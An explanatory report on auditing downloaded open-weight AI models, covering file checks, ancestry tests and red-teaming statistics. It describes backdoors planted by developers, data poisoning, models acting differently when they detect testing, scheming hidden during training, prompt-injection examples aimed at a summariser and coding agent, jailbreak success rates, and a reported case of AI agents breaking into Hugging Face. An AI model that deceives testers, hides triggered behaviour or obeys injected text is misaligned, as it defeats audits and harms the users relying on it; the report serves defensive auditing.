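# What audits can establish about third-party AI model weights, and the limits of red teaming and interpretability

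## What a model audit is and what kinds of claim it can make

A model audit is a structured investigation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that produces claims about the model, with supporting evidence. Developers audit their own models before release. An organisation that wants to use someone else's model also has reason to audit it, but is in a weaker position because it seldom knows how the developer built the model.

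The word "audit" also has narrower uses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines an audit as a formal review of compliance with standards, policies or procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding process, in which outside experts with deep access to a company's confidential information check its safety claims and practices. It treats models that anyone can download as a separate case. The procedure in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still applies to such models. The auditor takes a specified claim, a scope (the components under examination) and criteria for judging whether the claim holds, then assesses the evidence against those criteria.

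### Weights, fine-tuning and open-weight release

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine what the program produces. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves feeding the model text, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell what a model will do by reading them.

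Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make it refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and undo that work.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Most public releases fall between the two, with the developer publishing the weights but withholding the training data and code. The report's examples are Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The BigScience project also released the data and code for its model, BLOOM. Open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so they are serious candidates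 for real work.

Releasing model weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. If a hazard came to light, OpenAI would have no reliable way to stop people using the existing copies. People who download the weights gain control over their copy, but the developer can no longer fix problems for them centrally.

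Organisations often download a model to have control over it. Sensitive data stays on their own machines, and no provider decides what the model may discuss. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators analysed the attack with an open-weight model on their own hardware. The news outlet The Record reported that their forensic work had run into usage restrictions elsewhere.

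The running example is an invented company that handles confidential documents, maintains much of its own software, and is considering one open-weight model from an outside developer for two jobs. As a summariser, the model would run on a machine with no network connection and summarise long internal documents for staff. As a coding agent, it would work towards a goal on its own by reading the company's code, running commands, changing files and using credentials for internal systems. Both jobs would use the same weights. A bad summary would cause harm by misleading its readers, but the agent could run a damaging command before anyone had reviewed it.

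### Four sources of trouble

The company has four things to worry about: a careless developer, a malicious developer, an outsider who tampers with data or files, and a model that behaves differently when tested.

Carelessness includes any flaw that the developer neither wanted nor caught. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then reverted to an earlier version after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. In a similar case with higher stakes, OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in found evidence that the company's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour that contributed to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

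A malicious developer can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a phrase, a topic or a situation. For example, the company's coding agent could write sound code except in projects that use a certain payment library, where it would leave a subtle security hole. The developer also chooses what to publish about the model and can prepare the weights for the tests it expects. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, of which only the highest can rule out significant deception by the audited company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, even for auditors with confidential access that no downloader has.

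Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists three ways outsiders can compromise a model: they can put malicious text on web pages that developers later collect as training data, fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data and pass it on, or alter the weights directly in transfer or storage. The poisoning need not be sophisticated. Open-weight models are more exposed than closed ones because they often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution. Casper and colleagues note that any single participant in this process can introduce a harmful behaviour. The software around the weights is also a risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that weaknesses in parts of the AI supply chain can let an attacker run malicious code.

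The remaining worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, treats this as a by-product of general reasoning about circumstances, so nobody has to plant it. The paper names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results are partly due to the testing itself.

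These sources can combine, as when a careless developer collects training data that includes a web page poisoned by an outsider. Telling them apart still helps, because the resulting failures appear on different kinds of input. Ordinary inputs can set off a flaw that nobody tried to hide, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. Someone who plants a trigger chooses an input that they expect testers not to try.

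### What an auditor can see

Auditors have two broad families of methods, red teaming and interpretability. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures. In AI, this usually involves people or programs trying one prompt after another to get outputs that the model should not give. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games by way of computer security. Interpretability methods study a model's internal computation instead of only its outputs. They analyse activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing an input.

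The methods an auditor can use depend on the access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard terms. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output) and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers the levels in between. Outside-the-box access is separate from these and covers the training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

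A company that downloads open weights has complete white-box access, which is more than most outside auditors of closed models get. It usually has very little outside-the-box access, perhaps a summary document and a licence. Definitions of white-box access vary, which can mislead readers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data and the record of how a model was made, so by its definition the downloader has only partial white-box access.

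Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing cannot support a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs for testers to try them all, so they guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss anomalous failures and backdoors. The results also depend heavily on how testers phrase their questions. A developer who knows the questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers does not solve the problem, because language models' explanations tend not to match the computation that produced the answers.

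White-box access also lets an auditor use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause harmful behavior. This search finds strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would not think to type. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can restore abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

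Casper and colleagues illustrate interpretability with a model that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics in a form it could act on. That failure is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of innocuous conversations.

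While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) qualify the case for access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks, varying how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it received and how large it was.

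Looking inside a classifier reduced the error in estimating its fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. Auditors who saw only the final answer scored 0.5, no better than guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, no matter how many queries they had.

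The third task was detecting lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised the detectors' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With every layer and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

That drop matters more to the downloading company than the rest of the study, because the company already has access to every layer but doesn't know in advance what misbehaviour to look for. In the study, access alone did not make up for not knowing.

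### Six kinds of claim

A sound audit can still leave readers believing something it did not establish, usually because one kind of claim is mistaken for another. It therefore helps to distinguish six kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example for the coding agent | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | It copied a password into a shared log | One reproduced instance |
| How often the failure occurs on a stated set of inputs | It does so in 2% of tasks sampled from last year's work | A count over a defined sample |
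| The failure never occurs | It will never send code outside the company | More than testing: an argument from the model's mechanism or design |
| Why the model behaves this way, or who intended it | The developer trained it to favour a weak encryption library | Internals for the mechanism, training data and records for the history |
| Where the model came from | This file is the one the named developer released | File checks and comparison with related models |
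| How the deployed system will behave | With our tools and permissions, it will be safe enough | Tests of the whole system on realistic work, and monitoring |

A single example is enough to show that a failure is possible. If the agent copied a password into a shared log, it can do so, no matter how many other sessions go well. The auditor still has to confirm that the output was a failure and that it recurs. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure multiplies by a hundred the odds that the model is capable of the harm. A clean result barely changes those odds when the harm is rare.

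Passing every test cannot prove that a model never fails, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Suppose two models behave identically except that one has a backdoor triggered by a single one of these prompts. Every test that misses the trigger gives the same result on both models, so the results cannot show which one the company has downloaded. Running more tests improves the chance of finding the trigger, but by a negligible amount unless something narrows the search. Many models' outputs are also partly random, so a prompt that passed once may fail on a later run.

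Casper and colleagues state that, without additional assumptions, finitely many queries guarantee nothing about a black-box system. Those assumptions have to come from something other than the queries, such as an understanding of the model's mechanism, but nobody yet has one for a whole large model. Older branches of engineering draw on several sources at once, including formal analysis, operating experience, design rationale and independent assessment, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper faults Google DeepMind for resting a claim of absence almost entirely on behavioural tests.

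Clean tests provide evidence about how often a harm occurs, and Kaur finds that even a modest number of them is real evidence when the harm is common. But the measured frequency depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, including, in Kaur's account, how the testers prompted the model, how they scored its answers, what threat they had in mind and how they drew their sample. Open-ended red teaming is a poor source of such figures because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, it changes the set of test inputs as it discovers new attacks. For example, a skilled attacker's 30% success rate is weak evidence of how often the summariser will garble an ordinary contract.

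A model's internals may show which computation produces a behaviour, but they do not show whether the developer wanted it. A slanted summary, for example, can come from unbalanced data, a deliberate choice or poisoning by an outsider, and the final weights might look much the same in each case. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developer's record of what it changed when something went wrong. It argues that a bad tendency may surface midway through training and then disappear from view before release. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, and it admits to being very uncertain whether scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) is easier to detect at that stage. Even if it is not, the final weights alone do not show what the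 developer intended, and a downloader generally has none of these other materials.

A claim about the deployed system needs the most support. Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour under test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those in use, and passing must reflect a general property of the model instead of a fit to those particular tests. Evaluation awareness threatens the third condition. The deployed system also includes more than the model, and CSET notes that testing a language model by itself will not reveal failures that come from its interactions with other services. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

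The company's two proposals differ most on this last kind of claim. For the summariser, the model is nearly the whole system, its inputs resemble documents the company already has, and staff can check summaries against the originals, so a well-measured error rate may be enough to decide on. The coding agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its permissions and the text in the code it reads, some of which strangers wrote. For some of its possible actions, a low error rate would not be enough. The company would want assurance that the agent never takes them, which testing cannot provide.

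## Identifying the weights and tracing where they came from

Before testing how the model behaves, the company has to know which model it has and whether it can safely open the files. The first checks are quick and do not involve running the model. They mostly guard against outsiders tampering with the files and do very little about a careless or malicious developer.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If the company's hash matches the one the developer published, the company has an exact copy of the developer's file, which rules out corruption or tampering in transit. This only works if the published hash is genuine, and an attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can often replace the hash next to them too.

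Digital signatures deal with that problem. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The format lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights and configuration, and puts one signature over the whole list, so nobody can swap a single file unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that users check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. It also recommends that developers sign early, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication.

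Many models have no usable signature, though NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let developers sign their uploads but did not publish the developers' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on Hugging Face to verify the signatures.

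Many people also run a quantised copy of the file the developer signed. The copy stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap because quantisation changes the file, so the original signature no longer applies. The company can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself.

A correct hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the model behaves. If the developer planted a backdoor before publishing, the hash and signature will still be valid because the file hasn't changed since. Developers can also sign claims about a model, such as a test score or a list of training data. The signature shows who made the claim, which is useful if it turns out to be false, but not whether the claim is true.

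### Files that run code

Opening some model files can let an attacker take over the computer. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add malicious ones. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's official documentation warns against opening untrusted pickle files for this reason. The SafeTensors format removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to execute, only a header with the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers.

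Pickle is still common. Monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to research cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). *PickleBall* (2025) found that developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the pickle version in place, so the company should check which version its software loads.

Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous instructions. *DITTO* (2026) collected the results for 8,859 pickle-based models from popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The scans rated 5,840 of them safe and 21 unsafe, and marked the other 2,998 "caution". With warnings on a third of these models, the scans give the company little to act on, and refusing pickle files altogether is simpler.

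Safe weights can come with unsafe software. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and told users to run an accompanying script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that on Windows machines the script ran a function whose name suggested a checksum test, but which fetched commands from a public website. These commands led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

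The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attackers inflated that number, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The repository's popularity was therefore not evidence that it was safe. A signature check would have exposed the fake repository only if users knew to expect a signature from OpenAI.

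The script did not contain the final malware, so a scanner that looked only for known malicious programs could have missed it. The script could not have downloaded the malware on the summariser's offline machine, but an employee might well have run the script on a connected computer first. The company can read any code that comes with the weights, or replace it with software it already trusts.

Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malware scanning is a first defence against tampering with code, but it does not detect a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers and runs no forbidden instruction.

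### Inferring a model's ancestry

A valid signature identifies who released the file, but that developer may have started from somebody else's model. This matters to the company because a base model can pass on its flaws and licence terms. Hugging Face lets developers name the base model, but doesn't require it, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found more than 60% of models on the site name no parent.

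Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence of ancestry. Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning leaves much of the resulting pattern in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models share a starting point. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to resemble the unit at the same position in the other model. In unrelated models, the best matches fall at random positions. The test can therefore give the exact probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely by chance.

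Zhu and colleagues compared every pair among 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent.

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the units by their activations. It separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch, though it doesn't give exact probabilities.

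Neither test detects distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The new model can learn the old one's behaviour, but its weights start from a separate random initialization, so Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent.

Comparing activations directly is less reliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured the similarity of seven pretrained models, none derived from another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although under an established method, only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. One small Qwen model resembled an unrelated model slightly more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version. When they reset the seven models to random weights, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training evidently makes models more alike, perhaps because they learn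 from similar text.

Comparing outputs has a similar weakness. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random prompts and counted how often two of them produced the same next token. They inferred descent only if the agreement was clearly higher than with unrelated control models. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. But the largest model had 4 billion weights, and nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

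Comparing tokenisers, which split text into tokens, is a quick check. Identical tokenisers suggest that two models share an origin but don't prove it, since a developer can reuse a tokeniser without reusing any weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir combine several weight comparisons in a tool that reads a small sample of a model's file. In a small test with 15 models and eight possible parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and produced no false matches. The tool can only recognise parents in its database, which covers 37 base models. A strong match is therefore good evidence of descent, but the lack of a match may only mean that the database doesn't include the parent.

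In the same work, a quantised copy of one model scored 0.998 out of 1 against the original, but fine-tuned versions of a shared base typically score 0.99 or more against each other. A score that high shows which family a model belongs to, but it cannot rule out the kind of small malicious change the company worries about.

### The case of Composer 2

Outsiders can't make any of these weight comparisons when a developer keeps its weights private. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program on their own machine and found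 a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model.

Anysphere confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Anysphere had used Kimi under a commercial licence. Moonshot staff had also found the two tokenisers identical, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name the base model, and gives its results on internal coding tests and its running speed as the reasons for choosing it. In April, two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Anysphere to explain its use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

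The discovery depended on a revealing name that Anysphere could easily have changed. Comparing outputs might not have identified the parent model, since Nikolić and colleagues warn that extensive further training can hide it. An Anysphere employee said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Knowing the parent would have alerted customers to a possible source of flaws and political bias, but it would have left much of Composer 2's behavior unexplained.

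### What training records would add

Much of what happened during training cannot be recovered from the final weights. An auditor who also had the training data could search it for poisoned examples. Logs would show what the developer noticed and changed, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, would show when a behaviour appeared.

Developers seldom publish this material because it would help competitors copy their work. Disclosure can also be embarrassing, as it was for Anysphere. But VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA released two Nemotron models in March 2026 with their training datasets and the recipes for part of their training.

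A record of the order in which a model saw its training data can help show whether another model was derived from it, because models memorize recent examples slightly better than older ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models from families whose training order is public, checking whether each model predicted later examples better. For all but six, chance would produce such a strong link to the base model's training order at most about once in 100 million tries.

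That test assumes the developer's training record is accurate. A dishonest developer could take a finished model, sort some text by how well the model predicts it, and present the result as the training order. Publishing a hash of the order before training starts would prevent this, but the developer could still leave a few poisoned examples out of the record, because the overall pattern would remain.

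Several groups want to make such records harder to forge. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes signed statements, made during training, about the data and process behind each model. An attacker would then have to compromise both the system that produced the model and the one that signs the statements. This helps against outsiders, but a developer who controls both systems can still sign a false statement.

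A proof of training would be more demanding, because the developer would have to save checkpoints along with the data used between them, and a verifier would have to repeat some randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as training the model, so the verifier would check only a sample and could miss a short poisoned stretch. Honest repetitions also differ slightly because of how computers round numbers, so the verifier has to accept small differences, which a forger could exploit. Even an accurate record may contain poisoned data that the verifier fails to recognise.

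Apollo Research's July 2026 call for third-party training-run assessments relies on inspectors rather than proofs. The inspectors would see some or all of the checkpoints, data and logs. Apollo worries most about a model that learns to hide its goals. Such a model may reason openly about deceiving its trainers at first, then stop reasoning openly about it once the habit is established. Apollo thinks it more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in training but much harder to detect in the finished model. Nobody has yet observed such a model, and Apollo concedes that it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access.

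Secrecy is the biggest practical obstacle. Apollo proposes that inspectors work on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data can leave. This protects training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk. Inspectors could still remember algorithmic ideas, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements to protect those. Pilots could start with old training runs, whose secrets matter less.

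Apollo is more optimistic about cost because inspectors can work during training and need not delay a release. But it doubts that help with ordinary bug-fixing would justify the expense for developers, who do that better themselves.

Forged records are a harder problem for this proposal. In the lightest version, which only involves testing checkpoints, the developer may run the tests itself and send back the results. A review of decisions also starts from the developer's own notes. Apollo acknowledges that developers have an incentive to understate how much they trained away warning signs. Inspectors with direct access could catch some omissions, but a malicious developer could refuse to take part. An assessment would also have to state the hash of the final weights so that someone who downloads a model could tell whether it covered the same file.

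### What the company knows so far

If the company's model has a valid signature, uses SafeTensors and needs no code from the repository, the company can say that it has the file the named developer released and that loading the weights will not run a hidden program. If a weight comparison also identifies a base model, the company can look up that model's known flaws and test for them first.

These findings apply to both the summariser and the coding agent because they use the same file. The checks protect the company's passwords from malware in the download, but not from misuse by an agent. A model trained to leave security holes in projects that use a certain payment library would pass all of them.

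## Red teaming: how much a clean result proves

File checks don't show how the model behaves, so the company's next step is to run it and try to make it fail. A reproduced failure is easier to interpret than a clean result.

### Setting up the exercise

A red team starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into a definition of a successful attack, the range of goals attackers might pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and their knowledge of the system.

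Most published red teaming concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are a serious problem for a public chatbot, but the company's own staff have little reason to ask a summariser for instructions for making weapons. The company should worry more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads as part of its work. A hidden line in a contract could tell the summariser to leave out a penalty clause, or a comment in a public code library could tell the coding agent to send its credentials to the attacker.

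A model can resist one route of attack better than another. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1.000 out of 1 against known injection attacks delivered through connectors to outside services, but 0.910 against those delivered through search results and function calls.

The attackers can be people, programs or both. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. People are good at thinking of new approaches, and programs can try far more variations. An automated attacker is often another language model that rewrites its request after each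 refusal.

Testers also choose between single prompts and conversations. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker may begin with harmless questions and adapt to each reply. When there are thousands of answers, testers usually grade them with a program, which may search for refusal phrases, apply a trained classifier or use another language model to judge each answer.

The budget limits how many attempts the testers can make, and budgets vary widely. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end A100 chip searching automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few companies that download a model could afford anything similar.

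### The rule of three

Suppose the company runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures a day at a million requests a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean tests.

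The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use it instead of assuming that an operation is safe because no patient has yet come to harm. It takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

The 95% limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If the company knows that similar models fail on about one document in a thousand, 100 clean tests give it little reason to change that figure, even though the upper limit from those tests is 3%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining the tests with this kind of prior information. They warn that relying on the 95% limit out of caution can backfire.

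The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and the grading is accurate. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 100 documents does not give 10,000 independent tests, because the model may handle all versions of a document similarly. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The rule is useful for the summariser. If the company checks 3,000 summaries of documents drawn at random from its archive and finds no serious errors, the rate of serious errors on such documents is probably below 0.1%. At 200 summaries a day, that means at most about one serious error every five days.

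### When real inputs differ from the tests

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers left out, such as badly scanned documents, and the model fails on all of them. At a million requests a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day even though the tests had found no failures.

Even small differences in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

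One remedy is to test on real inputs from the past. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model write the last reply in each. From this it forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

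The company could test the summariser on last year's documents in the same way. It would learn less about the coding agent by replaying a single step, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and a different choice early in a task can lead to situations the old records do not cover.

A low failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Even if the agent leaks a password on only one in a billion ordinary requests, an attacker who knows one input that causes the leak can use it to succeed on every attempt.

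A planted trigger is the extreme case. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000 × 150,000 = 22.5 billion two-token phrases. Suppose one of them activates a backdoor and the testers try 10,000 prompts of random tokens, each containing 1,000 adjacent pairs. The prompts contain 10 million pairs in total, so the chance that the trigger appears in any of them is 10 million divided by 22.5 billion, or about 0.04%.

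The testers would need more than 15 million such prompts for an even chance of hitting the trigger. Adding a third token to the trigger would make the search 150,000 times longer. Real text is not random, so tests on ordinary documents would reach a common phrase much sooner, but an attacker can choose a phrase that almost never occurs. The 3/n rule still holds in this example because the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of random prompts, but someone who knows the phrase can still trigger the failure.

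### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test that records only pass or fail misses information, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The same prompt may get a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the thousandth. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without jailbreaks. When they took only the model's most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

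Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each prompt in the test they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let s(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests that for large n these scores often follow a straight line:

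ln(1/n) = a · s(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a much larger n. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of causing the failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Two more such steps give about 10^−1.8, or one chance in 60, for the worst prompt in 100,000. The forecast can show this risk even if no answer in the test was harmful.

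The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

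The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they do not cover an attacker who adapts to the model. They also depend heavily on the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. A backdoor would defeat the method, because a model's answers to prompts without the trigger may give no hint of what the trigger does.

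Having the weights lets the company measure the individual probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the original was a thousand times less likely to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the auditor must already know which harm to steer the model towards.

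### Recent jailbreak measurements

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, Cisco, November 2025) tested eight open-weight models. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private collection. The multi-turn test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker, with 96 malicious goals and five strategies. These conversations averaged five to ten turns.

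| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Conversations succeeded 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single prompts, so a clean single-prompt test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a longer exchange. The two tests also used different requests, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and graded the conversations, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may include errors in both directions. They credit Gemma's low figure to Google's safety work, but Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the group and may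 have been worse at following a long conversation.

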